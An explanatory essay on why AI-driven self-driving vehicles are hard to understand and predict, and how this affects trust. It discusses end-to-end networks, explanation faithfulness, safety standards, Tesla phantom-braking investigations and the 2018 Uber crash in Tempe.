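# Why people struggle to understand self-driving vehicles that use AI, and what this does to trust

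## Background: the parts of a self-driving vehicle, and what "why" and "trust" mean

A self-driving vehicle is a road vehicle whose computers do some or all of the driving. Cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, collect data about the surroundings, and software uses the data to steer, brake and accelerate. Engineers once wrote most of that software by hand, as rules another engineer could read, but neural networks now do much of the processing. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions of numbers that a training process sets from examples, and no single number is a rule or a reason. When such a vehicle does something odd, the people in and around it want to know why, but there may be no line of code that explains it.

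The difficulty of understanding self-driving vehicles affects trust, because people have to decide how far to depend on a machine whose workings they cannot follow. Researchers in machine learning, psychology and mathematical logic study this problem, and they use "why", "explanation" and "trust" in several senses. An example helps to keep these senses apart. A car stops beside a traffic cone at the edge of the lane and stays there, although the road beyond looks clear.

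### From sensors to steering

Driving software is usually described as having four steps. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects and their positions, such as a cone eight metres ahead on the lane line. Prediction estimates how everything on the road will move over the next few seconds. In this example, the cone will stay put, but the van behind may pull out. Planning chooses a path and a speed, which here means stopping. Control converts the plan into brake pressure and a steering angle. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) also lists localisation, which works out the vehicle's own position relative to a map.

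A modular system keeps these steps apart and passes data from one to the next in a form that a person can read. If the car stopped because perception had placed the cone half a metre too far into the lane, an engineer can find the wrong coordinate in the log. Some or all of the parts may still be neural networks. However, according to Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, later steps build on any perception error and amplify it, and hand-written rules and interfaces often break down in complex or rare scenes.

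An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network. The network takes in sensor data and outputs either a steering command or a short series of points for the car to follow, each with a set time. It learns by imitating recorded driving or by trial and error. The cone affects the output, but the network may not represent it as a cone. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) says that such models, when they lack a language component, offer "no principled mechanism for inspecting their internal reasoning". Tesla switched to an end-to-end system despite this drawback. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes the company's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, who called the modular approach "so much easier to debug" but found human values very hard to put into code.

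A vision-language-action model (VLA) for driving also uses language. Hu and colleagues give its general form as a = H(F(x)), where x is the camera images, the vehicle's speed and other state, and any text instruction. F is a large model that processes images and language together, and H turns F's internal result into an action, a. In some designs, H writes the path as text. In others, the language model runs slowly in the background and sends advice to a faster planner. Beside the cone, a driving VLA might state its reasoning as "cone marks a closed lane, stopping". Hu and colleagues count this as a gain in interpretability, but the formula doesn't show whether the path depends on the sentence.

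Vehicles in commercial service mix these designs. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, outlines its system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One learned component quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. Another, a vision-language model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle in the road. A "world decoder" uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. Training sends error signals back through the whole system, so it is end-to-end in the sense preferred by Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, who uses the term to describe how a system is trained, regardless of how many parts it has.

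The fast component also outputs a readable list of objects, and Understanding AI includes traffic cones among them. A log could therefore show the cone, but it would not show everything, because the list is accompanied by learned vectors that people can't read directly. A separate onboard layer then checks the paths that the network generates. A puzzling stop might come from the network or from this check, so an explanation of the network alone could miss the cause.

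### Who is in the car

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) bases these levels on the roles that a feature's design assigns to the human and the machine. The level depends on the feature in use, so one car can operate at different levels at different times.

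At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human driver supervises. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a one-page chart of the levels, states that the driver "must constantly supervise" and is still driving even with their feet off the pedals. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" is a Level 2 system. Tesla renamed it "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called the old name misleading, as Lambert reported in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026).

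At Level 4, the car drives itself under limited conditions and never requires the human to take over. It may have no pedals or steering wheel. Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, and the company says customers may receive it by the end of 2026 (Dow, 2026, *Tesla wants to sell you a useless car with no steering*). Waymo's robotaxis already carry passengers who do none of the driving. In May 2026, one of them, Elliot Slade, was riding on Highway 101 when the car reached a construction zone. The car "went through the cones and then sped up straight away," according to ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026). Police followed the car while Slade was stuck inside.

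Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with cones. In November 2026 California regulators banned Waymo from the state's freeways after a string of incidents, and the company paused freeway driving across the US. Aguilar Prieto reported in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) that the company had allowed freeway driving in five of its 13 operating areas. Days later Waymo recalled its fleet for a software update to address faults involving closed freeway lanes and manually controlled intersections, according to Hogan in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*.

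### Three questions in "why did it do that?"

Someone who asks why the car stopped beside the cone may want to know what caused the stop. In that case, the answer is that the perception system placed the cone inside the lane, the planner calculated that there was too little room to pass, and the controller braked. The person may instead want a justification, meaning the rule or goal that the stop served. Here, the justification is that cones mark a closed lane and cars must keep out of closed lanes. Or the person may want to know what would have changed the outcome. The car would have driven on if the cone had been thirty centimetres nearer the kerb.

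*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) calls explanations mechanistic when they give causes, teleological when they give goals or purposes, and counterfactual when they describe what might have gone differently. It sets aside mere descriptions, such as "the car stopped because it ground to a halt", which people often offer as explanations.

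All these answers can be true together, but one can also be true when another isn't. Suppose the network had reacted to a worker's orange jacket behind the cone. The closed-lane rule would still justify the stop, but it would not have helped cause it. In conventional software, a rule that people wrote can both cause an action and justify it. A learned component contains no written rules, so the justification for its actions has to come from somewhere else.

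A counterfactual can change either the supposed cause of an action or the action itself. "Without the cone, the car would not have stopped" changes the supposed cause, while "Had the car not stopped, it would have driven into the roadworks" changes the action and so shows its purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues make the same point with pedestrians on a crossing. Testing whether the cone caused the stop requires the first kind of counterfactual. The test removes the cone from the recorded scene, leaves the rest alone, and runs the software again to see whether the car still stops.

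Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain a vehicle's behaviour in 14 short driving scenes, then had 382 others judge the explanations. The judges rated explanations that referred to goals well above counterfactual ones. The best predictor of how good and how trustworthy they found an explanation was how much it seemed to refer to a purpose. Participants also mentioned the mental states of a self-driving car as readily as those of a human driver. Human onlookers wrote all the explanations, so the ratings show what people accept as a good reason for a car's behaviour but don't show what caused it.

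### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Research on language models has terms for that difference. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. A faithful explanation of the stop gives its actual cause. If the car stopped because of the orange jacket, "the lane is closed" is a plausible but unfaithful explanation, even though the lane is closed.

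The paper's example is a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written. Training makes its output resemble those explanations, but nothing guarantees that the output is linked to the decision it describes. The paper warns that where an explanation has legal consequences, a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) raises the same concern about large language models that explain their own answers, and argues that the way they learn favours plausibility. A driving VLA has such a model at its core, so its stated reasoning is open to the same doubt until someone tests it.

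Formal methods, which start from the justification, are mathematical techniques for stating what a system must do and for proving or checking that it does. The statement is called a specification and is often written in logic. For the cone, it might be "always (closed(lane) → not enter(lane))", which means that the car never enters a closed lane. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, not only those that come up in a road test, so its value depends heavily on those assumptions. If perception misses the cones, "closed" is false inside the software, and the planner can satisfy the formula while the car drives through the roadworks. Companies have proposed models of this type for judging whether a vehicle behaves safely, and Omeiza and colleagues list Intel's RSS and NVIDIA's SFF among them.

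### Who asks

The same stop raises different questions for different people, and they have very different amounts of time for the answer.

| Who asks | When | What the answer has to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising driver | Within seconds | Deciding whether to take over |
| Passenger without controls | During the ride | Knowing whether the car is waiting, stuck or in danger |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other driver | Within seconds, from outside | Judging whether the car is about to move |
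| Engineer | Afterwards, with logs | Finding the faulty component and repairing it |
| Accident investigator | Afterwards, perhaps without witnesses | Establishing the cause and who is responsible |

Omeiza and colleagues add regulators, auditors, repair technicians and insurers to the list. They expect lay users to be content with a friendly explanation that needs little background, while developers want detailed technical explanations. The two are hard to combine because a sentence short enough for a supervising driver to act on leaves out nearly everything an engineer would need to repair the fault.

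What a car needs to explain also depends on its level of automation. In *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2024) note that a partly automated car has to communicate clearly when it hands control to the driver, whereas explanations in a fully automated car may be only for comfort and trust. They also cite a study in which people tended to want explanations more for near-crashes and emergencies than for ordinary driving. A stop beside a cone fits neither category, because it is harmless but strange.

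Passengers may need more than comfort. Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving*, point out that people in highly automated vehicles have no way to contest decisions that may directly affect their physical safety. They see explanations that bring trust into line with the system's abilities as part of the remedy.

The standard case for investigators is the "Molly problem", put forward by the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency. A self-driving vehicle with nobody in it hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone, and no one sees it happen. Investigators have to work out the cause from what the vehicle detected and which road rules and signs it acted on. A merely plausible account would do the most harm here, because no witness could contradict it.

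### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Few of these people will ever fully understand the vehicle, so they use trust instead. Research on trust in machines began before robotaxis, with studies of pilots, ships' crews and plant operators. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. For a vehicle, that comes close to a person's willingness to depend on it. Reliance is what the person then does, either leaving the vehicle in control or taking over. Trust influences reliance but does not fully determine it. For instance, an operator may trust the automation but have no time to switch it on.

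Trustworthiness is how dependable the vehicle actually is. Trust is calibrated when it matches the vehicle's trustworthiness, an idea that Lee and See trace to work by Muir in 1987 and by Lee and Moray in 1994. Trust that exceeds trustworthiness is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust. Lee and See take two words for the behaviour that can follow from Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 paper, *Humans and Automation*. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in for 24 hours while a faulty navigation system let the ship drift off course and aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did.

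A single overall level of trust in a self-driving vehicle will rarely be right. Waymo reports that, over more than 100 million miles, its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers would have had, yet it recalled the same fleet over closed freeway lanes. Calibrated trust in those cars would have been high on an ordinary street and much lower where cones closed a lane. Lee and See call this specificity, meaning that trust follows the particular function and moment.

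They also distinguish three bases for trust: performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A passenger who has had a hundred smooth rides has plenty of evidence about performance but almost none about process, and trust that rests on a single basis can be fragile. Explaining why the car stopped beside the cone is an attempt to provide evidence about process, but experiments are needed to test whether it succeeds.

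Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, define calibrated trust more strictly, as trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. By that definition, a passenger's trust in a safe car is not calibrated if it comes from the car's soothing voice. They also think researchers have applied the idea too widely, since it requires some way to tell whether the machine was right. In driving, there often is one, because a collision is plainly a failure, but it is less clear how long a car should wait beside a cone. Calibration is also hard to measure, because researchers commonly gauge it by how often people go along with the machine, and a passenger without controls has little choice once the ride has begun.

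## What a written program can show and a trained network cannot

Even with full access to the software, how much anyone can find out about a car's decision depends on whether people wrote the rule behind it or training produced it. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) comes up behind a stationary van and brakes.

### The written rule

Suppose the engineers started from a hazard, that the car runs into a stopped vehicle, and derived a requirement from it: brake hard if the time to collision falls below two seconds. Time to collision is the distance to the obstacle divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A programmer then turned the requirement into a line of code:

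`if time_to_collision < 2.0: brake_hard()`

In a written program, a comment beside a line of code can give the number of the requirement that the line implements. A test with the same number can put a simulated van in the road and check that the car stops. Engineers can follow these links from the hazard to the code or back, which they call traceability.

When the van is 18 metres away, the time to collision is 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 seconds, and the car brakes. The log records the type of object, its distance, the closing speed, the calculated time to collision, the threshold and the command. All three kinds of "why" have an answer. The cause is that 1.8 seconds is below the 2.0-second threshold, and the justification is the requirement. The counterfactual is that at 21 metres the time to collision would have been 2.1 seconds, and the car would not yet have braked.

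An engineer can also find fault with the rule before anyone drives. If hard braking reduces the car's speed by 6 metres per second every second, the car needs v²/12 metres to stop from speed v. Under the rule, it starts to brake 2v metres from the van. Above 24 metres per second, or about 86 km/h, the stopping distance is longer than 2v, so on a motorway the car would brake too late. Colleagues can debate whether to raise the threshold or make it depend on speed, and they know which line to edit.

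Readable steps also help to separate a flaw that caused a crash from one that merely existed. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. 4brad's *New NTSB report is out*, a commentary on the federal investigation, first listed an inability to recognise pedestrians away from crosswalks among the problems, but later corrected this. The software had never classified the victim as a pedestrian, but for other reasons, and a real flaw in how it predicted the paths of people outside crosswalks had played no part in the crash. The correction was possible because classification and path prediction were separate steps. However, if a learned component chose the label, a log of labels won't explain the choice.

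### The same decision in a network

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, trained steering networks modelled on PilotNet, an early end-to-end design from Nvidia. The larger ones have nine layers and take in a colour image of 200 by 66 pixels, which comes to 39,600 numbers. Suppose a network with this design had learned to brake from recordings of human drivers.

Each of its roughly 107,000 neurons does one small sum. It multiplies each of its inputs x by a weight w, adds the results and a constant b, and passes on the total if it is positive or zero if it isn't:

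output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

A neuron might have three inputs, with weights of 1.5, −0.8 and 0.6, and a constant of 0.1. Pixel values of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4 give a total of −0.08, so it outputs zero. If the middle pixel darkens to 0.7, the total becomes 0.08 and the neuron switches on. Neurons in the next layer do the same with the outputs of this layer, and so on until the last layer produces a single number, say 0.83, which the car applies as 83% braking.

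The network got its weights from training. Whenever a human driver in a recording braked and the network's output was too low, the training program adjusted the weights slightly to raise that output. After enough of these adjustments, the network brakes for vans, although nobody chose a two-second limit.

| In the log | Written rule | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Stopped van, 18 m ahead, gap closing at 10 m/s | 39,600 pixel values |
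| Steps in between | 18 ÷ 10 = 1.8 s | About 107,000 neuron outputs |
| Condition for braking | 1.8 < 2.0 | No entry |
| Command | Brake hard | 0.83 |
| Where the numbers came from | A numbered requirement | A training run on a set of recordings |

The network's log is complete in the sense that anyone with the image and the weights can recompute the 0.83 exactly. But it has no entry for a van, a distance or a limit, and nobody can tell from it what the car would have done at 21 metres. To find out, someone has to produce an image for that distance and run the network again.

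The log also does not show that the van's position mattered. In a forum summary from the US Transportation Research Board (TRB, 2023), one speaker described machine learning as "self-taught statistical correlations" that may rest on unexpected features, such as colours or red lights. The speaker gave the example of a system that has learned to associate yellow with taxis, since few people wear it, and then encounters a person in yellow. The braking network could likewise have learned to respond to red tail lights, which would work well until it encountered a van with its lights off.

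Reading all the weights in a trained network would not explain its behaviour, partly because there are so many. Tesla's current driving network has about 10 billion parameters, and a person who read one every second would need more than 300 years. Even a network small enough to print out would be hard to understand, because each weight's effect depends on the weights before and after it, and the same weight may contribute to the response to vans, kerbs and shadows. Drawing on earlier work by Salay and colleagues, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) point out in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that training on the same data can also produce different weights.

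A deeper problem is that a trained network may contain no reasons to find. Somebody argued for the program's threshold of 2.0, whereas training set a weight to 0.31 because that number reduced the error on the training recordings. Experiments can still uncover what parts of a network respond to, and bound propagation, the technique Ghalan and colleagues use, uses the weights to compute a range that the output cannot leave. That range is a useful guarantee about what the car will do, but it doesn't explain why the car does it.

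An engineer who wants the written program to brake earlier can change 2.0 to 2.5 and retest whatever depends on that line. To make the network brake earlier, the engineer adds recordings and trains it again, and the new weights may also change how the car behaves at a junction that has nothing to do with vans.

### Safety standards and the list of failures

Car makers have to convince themselves, and often regulators, that software like this is safe. The standards they use were developed for parts whose possible failures an engineer can list.

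ISO 26262 covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It requires the maker to identify hazards, grade each from A (lowest) to D (highest) on a scale called ASIL, and set matching safety requirements for every component. It arranges software work in a V, with requirements, design and code running down the left side and tests running up the right. Each level of testing checks the level of design opposite it. The two-second rule fits this process well. The measured distance may be too long, the speed may be out of date, or the brake command may get lost, and an engineer can add a safeguard for each.

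The corresponding list for the network has one useful entry: the output is too low for some images. Nobody can write out which ones, because the number of possible images of that size, with 256 brightness levels per value, has more than 95,000 digits.

ISO 21448, the standard for "safety of the intended functionality", covers the risks that remain when nothing has malfunctioned. For example, a working camera may still fail to pick out a white van against a low sun. Makers who follow the standard look for such triggering conditions and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. It suits learned components better than ISO 26262 does, since a network that misjudges an image isn't broken in the ordinary sense. But the search for triggering conditions has no natural end, and intuition is a poor guide to where to look. On one of the two roads simulated by Ghalan and colleagues, low sun changed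 the images most because it left the whole road in the shadow of the terrain, even though it sounds milder than fog or night.

Two newer documents go further. ISO/PAS 8800 addresses AI components directly, including the data used to train and test them. UL 4600 covers the whole autonomous product and requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Under either, a maker can trace the requirement about stopped vehicles to thousands of recordings of cars stopping behind vans, and from there to a test score, but not to a part of the network that carries out the requirement.

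According to Ghalan and colleagues, the end-to-end networks that drive best are the least suited to the enumeration that all four standards assume. Makers compensate with testing, which is slow to prove anything about rare events. Ghalan and colleagues report that on a motorway with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, showing an improvement at the usual 5% significance level would take about 6.62 billion test kilometres, and changing a parameter means running the tests again.

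Neural networks cause only part of the difficulty. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, argue that conventional risk analysis relies on engineers finding every cause of danger at the design stage, which the complexity of the road makes unrealistic for any self-driving vehicle. A hand-written program would also meet situations its programmers hadn't listed. Its advantage is that they can then find the missing rule and add it.

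### Why makers gave up the written rules

The van is an easy case. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports a harder one from a post on X by Tesla's Elluswamy, in which a car must either drive through a puddle or move briefly into an empty oncoming lane. A rule for the puddle would need thresholds for its depth, how far ahead the road is clear and how fast an unseen car might arrive, and each threshold would depend on the others. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, similarly told Understanding AI that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving.

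Tesla's software learns such judgements from human drivers, and it can learn their habits too. InsideEVs reported that during a demonstration of version 12, the car slowed at a stop sign but rolled over the painted line without stopping. Elluswamy remarked that only 0.5% of people come to a full stop. A network can learn a rolling stop from its examples without anyone deciding that it should, whereas in a written program somebody would have had to code and approve it.

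The other attraction is that training can adjust the whole chain at once. The error signal from bad driving reaches even the layers that process the camera images, so those layers come to preserve whatever helps the car drive well. But people may have no word for what they preserve. Atakishiyev and colleagues say the car industry generally sees this as a trade-off between safety and explainability.

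People still dispute whether that trade makes driving safer. Mobileye, which competes with Tesla as a supplier of driving systems, argued after the version 12 demonstration that an end-to-end system might reach a few hours between failures, far short of what a driverless car needs. That estimate is now out of date. By mid-2026 Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and without a major accident, according to 网通社's *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026), a Chinese news report. That distance is less than a thousandth of the 662 million kilometres per fatal accident in the motorway example, so it is too short to show much about the risk of death.

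### What the cars of 2026 contain

Tesla has moved furthest from written rules. Electrek's *Tesla finally releases FSD v12, its last hope for self-driving* quotes the version 12 release notes, which describe a single network for city streets "replacing over 300k lines of explicit C++ code". Elon Musk said that version 11 had code for roundabouts, but no line in version 12 mentioned them. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla extended this approach to motorways in late September 2024. Tesla released version 15 in November 2026, enlarging the network from about 1 billion to about 10 billion parameters. Its robotaxis run the same software, so supervising drivers and passengers without a steering wheel now depend on the same learned component.

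Version 15 also brought back some information that a driver can read. Nedelea's *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* describes a new display that generates a moving picture of the street, with an arrow for the roundabout exit the car is going to take. A driver can therefore check what the car is going to do before it acts. The arrow doesn't show why the car chose that exit, or why it might brake halfway round.

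Waymo, by contrast, began with many specialised modules, such as one to detect pedestrians and another to tell when a light turns green. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the result "modular spaghetti" that nobody could maintain at scale. The company now uses a few large models but has kept its readable list of objects, which engineers can compare with what was really in the scene. In the case of the van, they could at least establish whether the software had detected it.

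A separate layer tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes this layer as a hard backstop, but also as AI-based, with techniques from reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and reasoning "inspired by Generative AI". A limit such as a minimum gap may be readable while the judgement that a path will break it comes from another network. If this layer made the car brake for the van, the log might record the limit but not how the network judged that the path would break it.

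Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems had not met the company's safety bar at the scale it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). His claim carries some weight because Waymo has tried these systems. But Axios also notes that Waymo would benefit commercially if regulators held newer rivals to a standard it can meet because of its long head start.

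Wayve, a British company, trains one large model for the entire driving task and presents this as a break with hand-engineered components. But its own diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system", which Understanding AI noticed but could find no details about. The label "end-to-end" is also a poor guide to platforms built on Nvidia's technology. In 2023, Sifakis and Harel described both Nvidia's and Waymo's platforms as end-to-end solutions based solely on machine learning, which does not fit the readable lists and separate checks in Waymo's current cars. An investigator who wanted to know what a given car could show after a puzzling stop would need to ask which intermediate values it stores and what can override the network.

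### Opaque programs and unreliable drivers

A sceptic may reply that written code was never that clear, and that the reasons in a program are not much use if nobody understands it. Tesla's old program had more than 300,000 lines, more than one person could keep in mind, and Waymo's own engineers gave up on their modules.

But understanding a whole program is a different task from following one decision through it. An engineer with the log of the braking car needs to read only the lines that ran, and those lines contain names such as "time_to_collision" that people chose to be understandable. Mathematical proof can also establish far stronger claims about large programs than anyone could reach by reading them. Ghalan and colleagues mention the compiler CompCert and the operating system core seL4, which both have proofs that a computer has checked.

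Some numbers in written code have no real reason behind them. If an engineer tried 1.8 and 2.2 and kept 2.0 because the ride felt smoother, the log will contain the threshold, but nobody will be able to justify it. The threshold is then not so different from a weight in a trained network. A program with thousands of such hand-tuned numbers loses much of its advantage over a network, though the numbers still have names, so an engineer can see what each one is for.

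Human drivers can't reliably show why they acted either. A driver who brakes behind a van leaves no log, and may sincerely say "I saw the van" after reacting first to brake lights in the next lane. Societies license such drivers anyway, so it can seem unfair to demand more of a machine.

Driver licensing depends on shared knowledge about people, not on drivers' explanations. An examiner who has watched someone stop for a van can assume that they will stop for a lorry or a horse, and everyone knows roughly what drink and tiredness do. Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a network, whose errors may not resemble human ones. A fault in a network also spreads further than one driver's bad habit, because all the vehicles in a fleet share the same weights, and the fault remains in every vehicle until the company finds the cause and removes it.

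Still, an investigator can rerun a network on the stored image with the brake lights edited out and see whether its output changes. The same test is impossible with a human driver, who can't be put back in the same moment.

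## Why learned components make a vehicle hard to predict

A self-driving car's neural network will usually produce the same output each time it is given the same image, because training has ended by the time the car is on the road and the network's weights no longer change. This applies even when the output is a probability, such as an 83% chance that a shape is a pedestrian. When the car does something odd, people may still think the network acts partly at random, and even specialists use language that suggests this. *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving* (Burgio, Ferrando and Villani, 2024), for example, describes AI components as "probabilistic and non-deterministic".

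The same input can produce different outputs. A driving VLA may pick its words partly by chance, and some processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding slightly. In practice, it matters more that no two images on a real road are identical. A car that comes up behind the same parked van twice gets different light and a different angle, and so different pixels. Even in a simulator, Ghalan and colleagues had to fix the length of each time step, make sure every steering command took effect at the intended moment, and turn off the background loading of textures to make a drive repeatable.

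Most of the unpredictability comes from what the observer doesn't know about the system. An engineer who has the image of a van ahead and the model's weights can calculate the braking command before the car carries it out, but a passenger looking at the same van can't.

### Measuring surprise

Information theory, the mathematics of messages and uncertainty, has a measure for this. The surprise of an action is the negative logarithm of the probability p that the observer gave it beforehand:

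surprise = −log₂ p

With a base-2 logarithm, the unit is the bit. An action the observer thought had a 50% chance carries 1 bit. If a passenger expects the car to stop at a certain kind of place 1 time in 100, a stop there carries −log₂(0.01), or about 6.6 bits, which makes it slightly more surprising than a fair coin landing heads six times in a row. The same stop carries about 0.01 bits for an engineer who has already run the network on the image and is 99% sure the car will stop.

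Suppose the car stops at 10% of cones, but the passenger expects it to stop at 1%. Each stop carries 6.6 bits of surprise and each cone where the car doesn't stop carries almost none, so the average is 0.68 bits per cone. A passenger who had learned the true rate would average 0.47 bits, and one who knew exactly which feature of the scene made the network stop the car would average zero. More rides can correct the passenger's estimate of the rate, which reduces the average by 0.21 bits. The other 0.47 bits will remain until the passenger knows something about what triggers the stops.

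### Scenes that are rare in training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its average error over a set of recordings. A kind of scene that appears once in a million recordings hardly affects that average, so training hardly adjusts the weights for it. The network's response to such a scene then depends on patterns it learned from more common scenes, and Ghalan and colleagues note that driving networks generalise poorly in these cases. Testers can also miss failures in familiar weather, because a steering network may perform worst at an intermediate level of poor visibility that nobody recorded.

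A flooded road is a likely example of a rare scene. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo described what happened in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Most people would expect a car that has detected a flood to stop, so a display showing the water would have made it more surprising that the car drove on.

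Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles over how they responded to flooded roads. Its interim remedy kept the cars off fast roads when flooding was likely, but didn't change how they responded to water. The company left the cause blank on the recall form. Too few floods in the training data would explain the behaviour, but so would a badly chosen threshold in hand-written code.

### Learned shortcuts and phantom braking

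The braking network that responds to tail lights instead of vans is an invented example of a learned shortcut, but Ghalan and colleagues found a similar mismatch in a steering network they tested. They imitated fog with a standard optical formula, and the result matched the simulator's own fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road part of the image (1 would be a perfect match). The network still reacted far more strongly to the imitation than to the simulator's fog, evidently because of some difference that R² gave little weight.

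The longest investigation of a possible shortcut on real roads concerned "phantom braking". In February 2022, NHTSA began investigating about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. Drivers reported that the cars slowed sharply with nothing ahead while cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which closed the case on 29 June 2026, the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed. After removing duplicates, the agency counted about 25,900 incidents, most of them from Tesla's records, and found no collisions.

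NHTSA found that many complaints came from sunny roads with shadows on them, and that some of the behaviour in Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Both patterns suggest that the system had learned a shortcut. Dark shapes across the lane may often have been obstacles in the training recordings, and without radar the car may have had no separate measurement to contradict that association. But NHTSA did not establish this or any other cause, and its closing document mentions no counterfactual test, such as editing the shadow out of a recorded image.

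Shadows are unlikely to explain every slowdown. In a Washington Post analysis carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2022), about a third of the slowdowns happened on highways or two-lane roads, in situations such as a distant truck coming the other way. The complaints are also an imperfect measure, because NHTSA does not verify them and their number rose around recalls and news coverage. Tesla issued two updates in early 2022 to reduce unexpected braking, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well have helped, though some owners may have stopped reporting the problem. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect exists.

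### Changing labels and the Tempe crash

A perception system labels each object many times a second. When two labels have nearly equal scores, a small change in the sensor data can change which one scores higher, and any later step that depends on the label may then change its behaviour abruptly.

The best-documented example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. Uber gave the software's record of the trip to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. The software predicted an object's path from the object's earlier positions and the usual goal of objects with the same label, such as following the lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

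| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
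| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

The system reported no sensor fault and tracked the woman until the car hit her. But it never predicted that she would walk across the road, because each time it gave her a new label, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways.

Once the software did predict a collision, a written rule delayed the response. Uber was worried about false alarms, so the software held back hard braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It also could not brake at more than 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car needed about 27 metres to stop from 43 mph, but it had little more than 20 metres left when the software predicted the collision. It had nearly 50 metres left when the software first labelled the woman a "bicycle". After the one-second delay, the car could no longer avoid her within the braking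 limit. For such cases, Uber had chosen to have the car sound a warning and slow gradually rather than soften the impact by braking hard. The warning came 0.2 seconds before the car struck the woman at 39 mph.

Volvo built the car with its own emergency braking system. Uber's system switched it off because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize between commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

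The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the six seconds before the crash. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times by then. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

The NTSB attributes the software's failure to classify the woman as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk, which is the explanation that 4brad withdrew. This is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's own description of the software, which used crosswalks at the prediction step. Even there, the software could predict that someone it kept classifying as a pedestrian would cross elsewhere. The changing labels, the discarded positions and the delayed braking are all on record, but the reason for the particular labels is less certain.

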